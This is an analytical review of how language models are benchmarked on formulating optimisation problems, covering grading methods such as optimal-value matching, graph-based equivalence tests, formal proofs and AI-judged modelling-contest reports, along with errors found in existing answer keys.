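Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, though on planning puzzles instead of business problems. The language model writes the starting position and goal in a formal planning language, and a separate program searches for the moves. In the usual block-stacking puzzles, the description lists every fact separately, such as which block is on top of which.

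Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, correctly formalised only 30% of the 100-block puzzles. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers gave it the description one sentence at a time, had it write one line of code for each, and joined the lines. This is strong evidence for the objection, because the model never had to combine information from different sentences.

Jiang and colleagues then wrote 270 problems in which a short text describes a very large situation. Their example is a puzzle with 10,000 blocks, where all the even-numbered blocks are in one stack. Writing this out in formal code takes tens of thousands of lines. Performance often fell on such problems, sometimes by more than half even for the strongest models tested, but there were many exceptions. On problems about serving sandwiches to 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash still formalised 80% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash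 90%. Neither could complete the version with 1,000 children.

The researchers also let the models write a short Python program that generates the formal problem. The two stronger models then solved the whole benchmark. They had apparently understood the short descriptions but had trouble writing thousands of lines without a mistake. Qwen, however, sometimes misread the rule. In one sandwich problem, the last group of children wrapped round to include child 1, but Qwen divided the children in order.

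So the study confirms that standard descriptions make formalising easy, but it doesn't show that strong models fail when the description no longer matches the formal model line by line. Tests of optimisation modelling usually let the language model write solver code, which can already express a thousand similar constraints in one line with a loop. The models also don't have to choose a goal in either the compressed puzzles or the ContextMATH stories.

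### Tests that give less away

One way to make the problems more realistic is to stop supplying every number in its final form. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites problems from NLP4LP and Mamo so that the description contains no numbers and the data sit in separate tables. In some versions the model has to derive a number. For the workshop, the tables might give a desk's price and the cost of its timber and labour instead of its profit. In other versions the model has to predict a number from at least seven past observations. The tables may also contain irrelevant columns.

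The best scores reached about 0.77, and the models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score measures how close a model's objective value is to the correct one, not the share of problems solved. If A is the correct value and O is the value a model obtains, the score for a problem is 1 − |O − A|/|A|, with a minimum of 0. A program that doesn't run also scores 0. Someone who forgot the workshop's van would get $1,200 instead of $1,060 and still score 0.87. Partial credit therefore rewards formulations that omit a constraint, though it makes sense for predictions, since a sensible forecast can miss the true value.

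Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant data did little harm unless it closely resembled the relevant data. Models also struggled to use numbers they had derived. Instead of adding several components into a total, some wrote a separate, false constraint for each one. Supplying correct forecasts did not remove the gap in the prediction problems, so bad forecasting was not the only cause.

Some of the difficulty, however, comes from requiring the models to write in AMPL, a specialised modelling language. Many programs failed because they used names that the model or data file had not defined. Putting the data in separate tables didn't always lower scores, since all the proprietary models did better on the complex Mamo problems with tables than with the data in the text.

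Another design adds preferences, which are harder to formalise than strict limits. Suppose the carpenters would rather not work more than 50 hours a week in total. If this preference ranks above profit, the workshop should make 10 desks and no bookcases, earning $1,000. If each hour over 50 instead carries a $5 penalty, the workshop should still make 7 desks and 6 bookcases. That plan takes 59 hours and earns $1,060, or $1,015 after the $45 penalty.

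*ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) introduces SoftOR, a benchmark of 355 word problems about travel, nurses' shifts and other choices. In its method, also called ASTOR, the language model writes each problem in a special grammar that separates requirements from preferences, and ordinary software converts the result into solver code. With Gemini Flash models, ASTOR solved 88.5% of the problems, compared with 83.7% when the models wrote solver code directly and 52.7% when they answered without a solver. The grammar's advantage over direct solver code depends on the model, since the two methods tied at 80.0% when the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 45 of the problems.

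These scores are fairly high, partly because the wording usually shows which preference comes first. The wording of the 15 nurse-scheduling problems is less clear. Goel and colleagues replaced the numerical weights 1, 2 and 3 with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers", but scored the schedules with the original numbers. The phrases give an order, but they don't show that one strong preference is worth exactly three slight ones. Direct code-writing found the best schedule in 9 cases and came within two penalty points in the other 6. Some of those 6 schedules may result from reasonable readings of the text.

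A third approach is to collect problems that models are known to get wrong. In *Call for Contributions* (June 2026), Wiesemann of Imperial College London invited specialists to submit problems that matter in real operations and that current frontier models struggle to formulate correctly. The call's thirteen organisers included Madeleine Udell and Dongdong Ge, who helped create NLP4LP and IndustryOR. Contributors had until 31 August and could become co-authors of the resulting paper.

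Practitioners are likely to know which conditions a newcomer would overlook, so the collection could test inference much better than stories generated from finished models. But choosing problems because models fail on them guarantees low scores at the start, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail on a firm's ordinary problems. That estimate would require a sample of problems not selected for difficulty.

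## Deciding whether an optimisation model is correct

Whether problems come from real operations or textbooks, evaluating a model's formulations requires a rule for which ones to accept. The weakest rule is to accept any formulation whose program runs and for which a solver returns an answer. Zhu and Xu (2026) show in *ModelEquivBench* that this establishes little. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 formulate 173 problems, each described in two ways, and wrote software that tries to prove whether a formulation agrees with the reference formulation. The software could read 686 of the formulations. At least 109 of these (16%) provably differed from the reference in some respect, and for the others the software often could not prove either agreement or difference.

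### Comparing the best values

Optimal-value matching, which Goel and colleagues call the most common method, also requires the best objective value to be close enough to the one in the answer key. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the two values to agree to within one part in a million.

This catches many mistakes. The key for the workshop problem would be $1,060, whereas forgetting the van gives $1,200 and allowing fractions of a desk gives $1,066.67. But the method misses any omission that leaves the best value unchanged. Suppose the reference formulation is:

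maximise 3x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4

x ≤ 2

y ≤ 3

x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

Each unit of x is worth more than a unit of y, so the best plan uses the maximum of 2 units of x. That leaves room for 2 units of y, and the value is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10. A language model that omits the constraint y ≤ 3 also gets 10, because the best plan needs only 2 units of y. Its formulation passes, although it allows a plan with 4 units of y.

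If the limit on x is lowered from 2 to 0.5, the correct model's optimal solution has y = 3 and a value of 1.5 + 6 = 7.5. The faulty model's solution has y = 3.5 and a value of 8.5.

Solving again with altered data can therefore expose a missing constraint, but only if that constraint changes the answer under the new data. Lowering the limit on x to 1.5 would not have exposed it, because both models then give 9.5. Their answers differ only when the limit falls below 1.

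The tester also needs problems whose data is kept separate from the description, as in ComplexOR and NLP4LP. In *ORGEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Bench4Opt, a collection of 394 such problems, and tested each formulation on five random sets of data. For more than 60% of the formulations, the comparison failed because some of the random data left no feasible plan. About 6% of the rest matched the reference on some data but not on others. A careful tester would instead choose the data so that the reference has a solution and each constraint affects the answer at least once.

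Even this doesn't help when the problem is only to determine whether a workable plan exists. The objective is then a constant, such as 0, so every formulation that allows at least one plan gets the same value.

Optimal-value matching also rejects some correct formulations. *SOVER* (2026) points out that equivalent formulations can have different optimal values if one rescales the objective. Someone who calculates the workshop's profit in cents gets 106,000 and fails, although the plan is the same. Rounding can also cause a correct answer to be rejected. If fractions of a desk were allowed and the answer key listed $1,066.67, the exact answer of 1,066.666… would differ from it by about three parts in a million, which exceeds the tolerance Liu and colleagues use.

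Some testers are more lenient and accept a formulation if it matches the key with either whole-number or continuous variables. This is reasonable when a story doesn't make clear whether fractions are allowed. But a formulation whose solution includes two-thirds of a desk would also pass, because it gives $1,060 once the tester switches its variables to whole numbers. Liu, Wu and colleagues found that language models often have trouble choosing between the two types, so the lenient test lets a common formulation error pass.

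False positives matter more when developers train on the score. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the SIRL models by rewarding formulations whose best value matched the stored answer, including any that matched by luck. They used a stricter comparison to produce the stored answers. For each problem, they collected ten attempts and chose the one that agreed most with the others on the best value, whether the model maximised or minimised, and the numbers of yes/no and other whole-number variables. Testers could add the same checks with almost no extra effort. The checks would expose the fractional desks but not the missing limit on y.

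### Grading the parts

A more direct way to find a missing constraint is to compare the formulation's constraints with those in a reference. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) scores variables and constraints separately, using precision and recall for each. For constraints, precision is the share of those the language model wrote that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of those in the reference that the language model wrote. If we don't count x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, the formulation that omits y ≤ 3 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%.

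They also check the numbers inside each matched constraint. They put 100 random sets of values into both versions and calculate the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. They use a similar measure to compare the objectives.

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two small open models, DeepSeek Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on four problems from ComplexOR. They used six prompts:

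- a plain instruction
- a request to act as an expert
- a request to reason step by step
- a request to reason as if writing a program
- a request to write three formulations and choose the best
- a series of prompts that asked for the variables, objective and constraints in separate stages

This produced 72 formulations. In 53 of them, the optimal value matched the correct one to two decimal places, but 12 of those 53 lacked at least one of the reference's constraints. For example, GPT-5 wrote only 40% of the constraints for a diet problem under one prompt and still got the lowest cost right. Some of the omissions were harmless, since other constraints may already imply that quantities can't be negative.

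The hardest problem was to schedule aircraft landings with enough time between planes. The table averages the results over the six prompts.

| Model | Constraints recovered | Variables recovered | Prompts with the correct best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 79% | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeek Math | 74% | 33% | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 72% | 38% | 0 of 6 |

Under four of the prompts, GPT-5 left out a quarter of the constraints because it only partly enforced the separation between planes. Optimal-value matching would still give it full marks here, but with different arrival times such a formulation could produce a schedule with two planes too close together. GPT-5 reproduced the whole reference formulation only when it wrote the parts in separate stages.

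Scoring the parts can also penalise differences that don't matter. On a problem about choosing items within a weight limit, Llama often added a redundant constraint that its yes/no variables couldn't be negative, which lowered precision to 66%. The error measure has a similar flaw. The constraint 2x + 2y ≤ 8 allows the same plans as x + y ≤ 4, but the two left-hand sides give different numbers, so the formula records an error.

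Refai and Ahmed report a correlation of 0.92 between errors in the constraints and errors in the best value, and conclude that accurate constraints are the best predictor of a correct solution. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak because one Llama run probably accounts for most of the correlation. In that run, the error in the best value was 160 times the correct value, while in every other run with a reported gap it was no larger than the correct value.

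The method is more useful for diagnosis than for ranking models. Liu, Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to 100 incorrect formulations by a small Qwen model, using an LLM judge to find the errors. On average, only a third of the variables, constraints and objectives were wrong. Knowing which ones were wrong let them write training problems that targeted those errors.

### Comparing the structure

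Wang and colleagues' method, ORGEval, compares whole formulations without solving them. It turns each one into a graph with a point for every variable and every constraint, and a line joining each variable to the constraints that contain it. The points and lines are labelled with the formulation's numbers. In the example above, the points for x and y have the numbers that multiply them in the objective, 3 and 2. The three constraint points have the limits 4, 2 and 3, and each line has the number that multiplies the variable in that constraint.

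Two formulations count as equivalent if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that the points can be paired up so that all the labels and lines agree. The names and order of the variables don't matter. A formulation that omits y ≤ 3 has one fewer point in its graph, so the graphs no longer match, and the tester can see this without altered data.

Trying every possible pairing would take too long for large graphs, so ORGEval uses the faster Weisfeiler-Lehman test. The test colours each point according to its label, repeatedly updates the colours to reflect those of neighbouring points, and then counts the points of each colour in each graph. If the counts differ, the graphs are different, but two different graphs can also have the same counts.

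For example, suppose a manager is choosing among six equally valuable projects, but some pairs clash and can't both be approved. In one formulation the clashes form a ring, so that project 1 clashes with 2, 2 with 3, and so on until 6 clashes with 1. In another they form two separate triangles. Every project has exactly two clashes in both versions, so the colours are the same. But the manager can approve up to three projects in the first version and only two in the second.

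Wang and colleagues proved that the shortcut is reliable for a class of graphs they call symmetric decomposable. In these graphs, the points that don't have a unique colour can be split into groups with no lines between them. Every group contains the same colours, and no colour repeats within a group. The ring of projects fails this condition because its identical points are all connected. Every problem in Bench4Opt meets the condition, as do most problems whose numbers vary enough to tell the variables apart.

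The method is fast, taking 32 seconds on average to compare models of very large problems that no solver had yet solved. It also gave the same verdict for all five random sets of data in every case. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because a test that rejected everything would be just as consistent.

ORGEval's main weakness is that it rejects many correct formulations. A modeller can replace x + y ≤ 4 with x + y + s = 4, where s ≥ 0 is the unused capacity. Both versions allow the same choices of x and y, but Wang and colleagues deliberately count them as different models because s does not correspond to anything in the description. Their definition permits only renaming and reordering, so 2x + 2y ≤ 8 also counts as different.

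Experts often make much larger changes on purpose. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) notes that the choice of formulation can greatly affect solving time, which gives modellers a reason to rewrite a correct model. A structural test could therefore penalise good modelling.

A correct model is easy to mistake for a wrong one when it looks different. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a planner must open facilities to serve every customer. The correct model requires at least 1 open facility to cover each customer, and the supposedly wrong one requires at least 0.5. But if each facility either covers a customer or doesn't, the number covering that customer is whole, and any whole number that is at least 0.5 is also at least 1, so the two models allow the same plans. The second model is wrong only if facilities can partly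 cover a customer.

This makes ORGEval's scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 did best on Bench4Opt, with 54.8% each, while the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 48%. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up during long reasoning, but the scores can't rule out that reasoning models more often write correct formulations that look different from the reference.

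### Proving equivalence

Researchers have since looked for tests that accept unusual formulations without accepting wrong ones. EquivaMap, from 2025, uses a language model to work out how the variables of two formulations correspond. It then checks whether solutions translated from one to the other remain feasible and optimal.

Zhu and Xu's software tests equivalence by checking separately whether two models allow the same plans, rank those plans in the same order, have the same best value, and have the same best plans. The example with the missing limit on y shows why separate checks are needed, since that model has the right best value and best plan but allows plans that the reference forbids. The software supports each positive result with a proof in exact arithmetic and most negative results with a counterexample, which in this example could be the plan x = 0, y = 4.

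These proofs make it possible to check the simpler methods. Zhu and Xu's version of ORGEval rejected 51 of the 233 formulations that provably allowed the same plans as the reference. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because two models can allow the same plans and still have different objectives. But at least one rejected formulation, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote using five yes/no variables, matched the reference in every respect that applied. The structural test accepted the formulation Claude wrote from a different description of the same problem.

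This formulation also failed a value comparison, because the comparison ignored the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1. Models that allow the same whole-number plans can differ when fractions are allowed. For instance, if x must be a whole number, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 1.5 mean the same thing, but without that requirement the largest x is 1 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

Zhu and Xu found no case in which strict value matching wrongly accepted a formulation, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The software could determine whether the allowed plans were the same for only 246 of the 686 readable formulations, and they differed in only 13 of those, so few false positives could have been detected. The software also can't handle nonlinear models.

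Two newer systems aim for more general proofs. *SOVER* argues that a good test should treat the data as symbols instead of particular numbers, and should recognise equivalence even when a change of variables has turned a linear model into a nonlinear one. *FLARE* (2026) has an AI agent translate two formulations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and an automated prover then tries to prove that one is a valid reformulation of the other. A successful proof is much stronger evidence than a matching number. The weak point is the translation, because a valid proof will concern a different model if the agent copies a constraint into Lean incorrectly.

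### Errors in the answer keys

All of these methods assume that the reference is right, but it often isn't. Xiao and colleagues had eleven experts look for errors in seven datasets, with at least three checking each suspected error. They found three main causes of error. Some descriptions contained logical errors, such as a missing constraint that lets profit grow without limit. Others defined their data so poorly that nobody could solve the resulting model, and some sound problems had the wrong answer in the key.

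Xiao and colleagues then removed the faulty problems and tested several systems on the rest, but did not report the same systems' scores on the original data. The nearest comparison is with earlier scores that Liu, Wu and colleagues collected. The table shows both sets of scores for ORLM, a small Llama model trained for optimisation.

| Dataset | Problems with errors (at least) | ORLM, earlier score | ORLM, cleaned data |
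|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 54.0% | 24.0% | 42.9% |
| NL4Opt | 26.4% | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| ComplexOR | 24.3% | – | 50.0% |
| Mamo, complex | 23.7% | 37.4% | 59.5% |
| NLP4LP | 21.7% | – | 76.4% |
| OptiBench | 16.0% | 51.1% | 61.8% |
| Mamo, easy | 8.1% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

After the datasets were cleaned, ORLM's score rose on four of them and fell on NL4Opt. Wrong answer keys can explain a rise, because a correct formulation fails when the key is wrong. But the scores before and after cleaning come from different testing procedures. The faulty problems may also have been harder than average, so removing them may have made the datasets easier. The fall on NL4Opt shows that the testing procedure can affect scores as much as the cleaning does.

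Cleaning the data may also change rankings. In earlier results on the complex Mamo problems, Chain-of-Experts, a system of cooperating language models, scored 40.2% and ORLM scored 37.4%. On the cleaned data, ORLM led by 59.5% to 50.6%. Again, the cleaning may not be the cause, since Xiao and colleagues ran Chain-of-Experts with GPT-4o and its performance depends on the model it uses.

Small differences in score on these datasets probably mean very little. A model that correctly formulated every sound problem in the original IndustryOR could have scored as low as 46%. The cleaned version has at most 46 problems, so ORLM's 4.8-point lead over GPT-4o on that version is a difference of about two problems.

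### Whether the reference suits the client

Even with a corrected key, the reference may not be the model the client needs. If the reference for the ambulance problem and the language model's formulation both minimise the average wait, their best values and graphs match, and a prover could certify in Lean that they are equivalent. Both are still wrong if the town wanted to shorten the longest wait.

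Goel and colleagues say future work should define a measure of faithfulness to the original problem. For a problem like this one, the measure would need information missing from both the description and the key, and the tester would have to get it from the town.

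## Using modelling contests as tests

To test whether a language model can choose a goal, researchers need problems that leave the goal open, and modelling contests supply many. Small teams of students get a few days to work on an underspecified real problem. They make their own assumptions, build and solve a model, and write a report defending a recommendation. Human judges then rank the reports, and two teams with different models and answers can both win prizes.

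The best-known contests for undergraduates are the Mathematical Contest in Modeling and the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (together MCM/ICM), run by the American organisation COMAP. They attracted 27,456 teams in 2025. China has an undergraduate contest, CUMCM, and a postgraduate contest in which about 1 to 1.5% of participants win gold medals.

Contest problems differ in how much they leave the team to decide. A 2013 high-school problem asks where to put ambulances in six zones and states the aim, which is to cover as much as possible within eight minutes. A 2025 MCM problem about sustainable tourism in Juneau, Alaska, leaves the team to define what counts as sustainable.

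Researchers score AI entries either by grading the whole report or by checking the numbers in its final answer.

### Grading reports with AI judges

*ModelingAgent* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced ModelingBench, a set of 68 problems from COMAP's contests for middle schools, high schools and undergraduates. The language model can search the web and run Python code because human entrants can too. The researchers left out problems that required physical measurements or complicated images.

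GPT-4o judges each report as a modelling expert, a data analyst and two specialists in the problem's subject, such as an environmental scientist for a problem about forests. In each role it marks how well founded the model, data and analysis are, and how original the work is. A single judge marks structure and completeness. The final score is the unweighted average of the six marks.

| | Prize-winning human reports | Best AI system |
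|---|---|---|
| Structure | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Completeness | 98.8 | 88.0 |
| Basis of the model | 80.3 | 92.1 |
| Basis of the data | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Basis of the analysis | 85.3 | 74.9 |
| Originality | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Average | 84.6 | 82.4 |

The best AI system was DeepSeek-Chat, run as several agents with separate roles. According to these marks, it built better-founded models than the prize-winning students but scored lower overall because it left things out and analysed its results less well. The seven language models that Qian and colleagues tested this way averaged 73.5.

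People also ranked some of the solutions, and their rankings raise doubts about GPT-4o as a judge. The published percentages fit 24 rankings for each comparison. When people compared methods, they put the AI team's work first 11 times and the human experts' work first 10 times. When they compared language models, they put DeepSeek-Chat first only once, although GPT-4o had given it the highest score. They put QwQ-32B, which had scored 3.5 points lower, first 12 times.

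Qian and colleagues regard the rankings as support for their judge, because the two models with the lowest scores never came first. This is some evidence that GPT-4o can recognise weak work, but much weaker evidence that it can judge which of two good reports is better. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

Another benchmark based on the same contests gave the opposite result for humans and AI. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Agent*, introduced MM-Bench, a set of 111 MCM/ICM problems. Their system, running on GPT-4o, scored 11.88% higher than human solutions, took 15 minutes per problem and cost $0.88 per problem.

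The choice of human solutions may explain part of the difference. *Sci-Mind* (2026), which follows MM-Bench's scoring procedure, counts any solution that won an Honorable Mention or higher as expert work. The rubric also differs from ModelingBench's. It rates the analysis of the problem, the rigour of the modelling, practicality and the analysis of results, each from 1 to 10.

MM-Agent also assisted two undergraduate teams that became Finalists in 2025, a result in the top 2%. Contest judges, not an LLM, decided these awards, but the awards can't show how much of the formulation came from the students.

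### Writing criteria for each problem

MM-Bench uses the same rubric for every report, whether the subject is drug use or radar. A judge can easily give high marks for rigour to a report that uses the right technical terms but doesn't do what the problem required.

Liu, Huang and colleagues developed separate criteria for each of 97 problems from China's postgraduate contest. A language model divided each problem into subtasks, and experts corrected the division. The model then wrote three to five checkable criteria for each of seven stages in every subtask, from identifying the problem to analysing the results, and experts reviewed them. An LLM judge marked the reports against these criteria, with instructions to cite evidence and to treat anything not stated in a report as missing.

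To find out whether this worked, three students who had won medals in modelling contests scored AI-written reports too. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two graders give identical scores and near 0 when they hardly agree. For n reports and k graders, the version they used is:

ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

R measures how much the reports' average scores differ, C how much the graders' averages differ, and E the remaining disagreement. All three are mean squares, a standard measure of variation.

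The generic rubric from MM-Bench scored 0.012 and the new criteria scored 0.673. This is a large improvement, but the first figure doesn't prove that the generic rubric ranks reports at random. Suppose the experts give three reports 3, 5 and 7, while the judge gives them 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The judge has put the reports in the right order, but R is 3.125, C is 13.5 and E is 1.125, so the coefficient is only 2/12.5 = 0.16. It is low because the judge gives higher marks than the experts and uses a narrower range.

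Most reports scored between 6.5 and 8.5 on the generic rubric, and this narrow range is a defect whatever the ranking. One report on tracking targets by radar got 8.5 or 9 on every generic measure, although its code couldn't run and it had no valid results. Another, on predicting the properties of molecules, got between 8.5 and 9.5 even though it replaced methods that the problem explicitly required.

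The experts scored the reports on the same criteria as the AI judge, so the 0.673 mainly shows that the judge applies those criteria much as people do. It doesn't show whether the criteria reward what contest judges value.

Testing the judge on AI-written reports was a good choice, because agreement on human work may not carry over. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by language models. The correlation between AI and human marks for a correct result fell from 0.76 on human work to 0.62 on AI work. Agreement was highest where the criteria were structured, which supports Liu, Huang and colleagues' approach.

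*ReasModel* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark with 282 weighted requirements, based on the official evaluation criteria for 46 CUMCM problems. A report that uses one accepted method doesn't lose marks for leaving out another. The requirements count for half of the final score, general modelling quality for 35% and visual presentation for 15%. The judge can't give full credit for an exact-looking number unless the report shows how it follows from the data and assumptions.

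Ren and colleagues ran two language models alone, within MM-Agent, and within their own system, ReasModel. Both systems divide the work into stages, but ReasModel also checks the numbers in the report against the files its code produced.

| Language model | System | New benchmark (out of 100) | MM-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | 48.3 | 6.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MM-Agent | 47.4 | 7.12 |
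| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ReasModel | 70.9 | 7.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 57.3 | 7.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MM-Agent | 55.5 | 7.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ReasModel | 75.5 | 8.19 |

MM-Agent clearly improved DeepSeek's score on MM-Bench but slightly lowered it on the new benchmark. This is consistent with a generic rubric giving high scores to answers that look thorough but miss some of the problem's requirements. However, the two benchmarks use different problems, and MM-Bench scores a structured summary instead of the report, so these differences could also have contributed to the result.

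Presentation can also decide a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on the requirements and modelling quality with MM-Agent than when it worked alone, but its total was lower because its visual score fell from 72.9 to 54.9.

Some formulation errors would be hard for any judge to notice in a finished report. In one CUMCM problem, a factory takes defective products apart and reuses the pieces. ReasModel's first formula counted the value of these pieces but did not account for some of them being assemblies, which the factory can also take apart. In a test case, correcting this raised the value of the recovered parts from 5.0 to 19.4. The system found the mistake by auditing its derivation before it calculated any results. A judge who saw only a report with the first formula would have had to work through the factory's process to find it.

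### Where the AI reports lost marks

Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that language models understand problems well but execute their plans badly. The models did best at identifying and formulating the problem, and worst at solving, coding and checking results. In their work on ContextMATH, Cao and colleagues had instead pointed to formulation as the main obstacle.

In the postgraduate study, "problem formulation" means specifying the inputs, outputs, targets and constraints. Assumptions and equations belong to two later stages of the study's process, but "formulation" as used so far in this report includes them too.

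In the study's introduction, the stage scores are about 4 to 6 out of 10 for assumptions, model construction and solving, and 2 to 3 for coding and validation. The description in the results section is different, with scores for solving, coding and analysis often falling to around 5 or below.

The study also gives the full set of marks for three sample reports with four subtasks each, and the share of subtasks scoring below 8 that had each kind of fault. Both help to check these descriptions. The number of low-scoring subtasks can be worked out from the shares. For example, every share for o4-mini's model construction is a whole number of 125ths, so the total was almost certainly 125.

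| Stage | Average in three sample reports | Subtasks below 8, o4-mini | Subtasks below 8, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Subtasks below 8, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 8.2 | – | – | – |
| Formulating it | 8.2 | – | – | – |
| Making assumptions | 7.0 | 313 | 175 | 80 |
| Constructing the model | 7.4 | 125 | 53 | 16 |
| Solving | 5.7 | 152 | 142 | 87 |
| Writing code | 1.7 | 378 | 275 | 210 |
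| Analysing results | 4.1 | 372 | 216 | 165 |

The researchers chose the three reports to show high generic marks hiding serious faults, so they are not a random sample. The counts of low scores are more informative. Qwen3-235B scored below 8 for code on 210 subtasks, so it had at least that many, but it scored below 8 for model construction on only 16. Its average for construction must have been above 7, so the introduction's range of 4 to 6 can't be right for that stage.

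The counts also don't show a steady decline from one stage to the next. Low scores were more common for assumptions than for construction in all three models, and o4-mini had twice as many for assumptions as for solving. The main fault, found in about 70% of the low-scoring cases, was that reports stated assumptions without checking them. Unrealistic assumptions accounted for about 1% at most. Some percentages in the appendix's text differ from those in its tables, so the exact figures may be wrong.

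The poor marks for code are limited evidence of coding ability, because the judge marked only what was in the report. A model could know how to write the program and still score 0. The most common complaint about o4-mini's code, which applied to 89% of its low-scoring subtasks, was that the report contained no usable code. The researchers also didn't score any human papers, so the marks show how far the AI reports fell short of the criteria but can't be compared with the work of prize-winning students.

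A bigger problem is that the language models earned their high marks for the early stages after receiving the same expert-checked subtasks that the judge used, which contain much of the formulation. In the radar problem, the contest gives teams the measurements and asks them to track moving targets. The first subtask tells the language model to convert the measurements to a common coordinate system, calculate how uncertain they are, deal with mismatched times and mark outliers.

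The report then earns marks under the criteria for identifying the problem if it recognises the need to convert the coordinates and quantify the uncertainty. A model could earn these marks by restating its instructions, whereas a human team would have had to work out for itself that these were the right steps.

The study is good evidence that the models could build plausible equations once somebody had divided up the problem, but not that they could have divided it up themselves. A fairer test would give the model only the original contest problem and keep the subtasks for the judge. The low scores for code are probably out of date, because the models date from 2025 and those of late 2026 are much better at long programming tasks.

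### Checking the numbers

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers with software and uses no AI judges. Its benchmark, TB-MathModel, has 18 problems: A, B and C from CUMCM and MCM for each year from 2023 to 2025. Using recent contests gives some protection against memorised answers. An AI agent gets the original problem, its data and its figures, and has four hours to work without internet access. It then fills in a file of named results. For each problem, the software scores two to six numbers from the answer to one question, usually the last.

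The researchers collected 99 papers that had won the top award, Outstanding, and could use the numbers in 94 of them. Each problem has between 1 and 18 papers. Software compares the agent's answer with each paper, using only the quantities that paper reported, and averages the results, giving every paper equal weight.

Where a higher or lower number is better, the scoring is one-sided, so an answer loses no marks for being better than the prize-winning paper's. Suppose a prize-winning paper on the earlier workshop problem had found a plan worth $1,000, and an agent found the best plan, worth $1,060. The agent would lose marks if the test measured the distance between the two values, but it gets full marks under one-sided scoring.

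But an agent that forgot the van would report $1,200 and also beat the paper. Something similar may have happened in a problem about planting crops. The researchers calculated an exact best profit of 58.7 million yuan under one set of constraints, if the farm sells surplus crops at half price, but DeepSeek reported 70.4 million. Nobody can beat an exact optimum under the same constraints, so DeepSeek must have used different ones or made a mistake. A one-sided rule can't distinguish such an answer from a better plan.

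TB-MathModel separately checks whether each answer is feasible, and an answer that fails gets 0 for the whole problem. For example, in a problem about a field of solar mirrors, the reported power must be at least 60 megawatts and the mirrors must be between 2 and 6 metres high. The check rejected seven answers, four of them to the mirror problem.

Wu and colleagues also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify 624 statements about reported numbers, such as the claim that a probability lies between 0 and 1. The proofs show that the numbers fall within the stated limits, but not that the mirrors would produce 60 megawatts, which depends on the physics behind that figure.

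The table shows the average scores of four of the seven systems that the researchers tested, with three runs per problem.

| Language model | Overall, % | CUMCM, % | MCM, % | Cost for all 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58 | 82.9 | 46.2 | $246 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63.11 | 81.8 | 44.4 | $273 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81 | 77.0 | 42.6 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75 | 79.7 | 39.8 | $99 |

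GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is smaller than the ordinary variation between its runs. The gap between the two contests is much larger. CUMCM problems are mostly about engineering and optimisation, and their final numbers are fairly well defined. MCM problems are more open, which could make them harder to formulate but also makes prize-winning papers more likely to disagree.

When the prize-winning papers disagree, no answer can match them all, so a score of 100% may be impossible. It would help to know how well each paper scores against the others. If the papers also averaged about 46% on the MCM problems, GPT-6 Astra's result would look very good.

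DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score surprisingly fell from 59.8% to 48.1% when it used its maximum reasoning setting. The same uncertainty applies here, since longer reasoning may have led to worse formulations, or to formulations that were sound but less common among prize-winning teams.

### When the reference papers disagree or are wrong

One MCM problem is about momentum in tennis, the idea that a player who is winning points becomes more likely to win the next one. Of the 11 prize-winning papers, 10 concluded that the data support momentum and one concluded that they don't. An agent scores 10/11 (0.909) if it agrees with the majority and 1/11 (0.091) if it agrees with the other paper.

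The answer depends partly on what counts as momentum. Servers win most points in tennis, for instance, so a player can win several in a row just by serving well. An analysis that allows for this may reach a different conclusion from one that doesn't. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the score reflects which valid test the agent chose, not how well it modelled the problem.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 36.4% on this problem, which fits one run matching the majority and two matching the single dissenting paper. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek scored 9.1%, so they apparently matched the single paper in every run. Wu and colleagues say they exclude such split problems from the main ranking, but their published averages include this one. Without it, GPT-6 Astra would score 66.2% and DeepSeek 62.8%, narrowing the gap between them from 4.8 points to 3.4.

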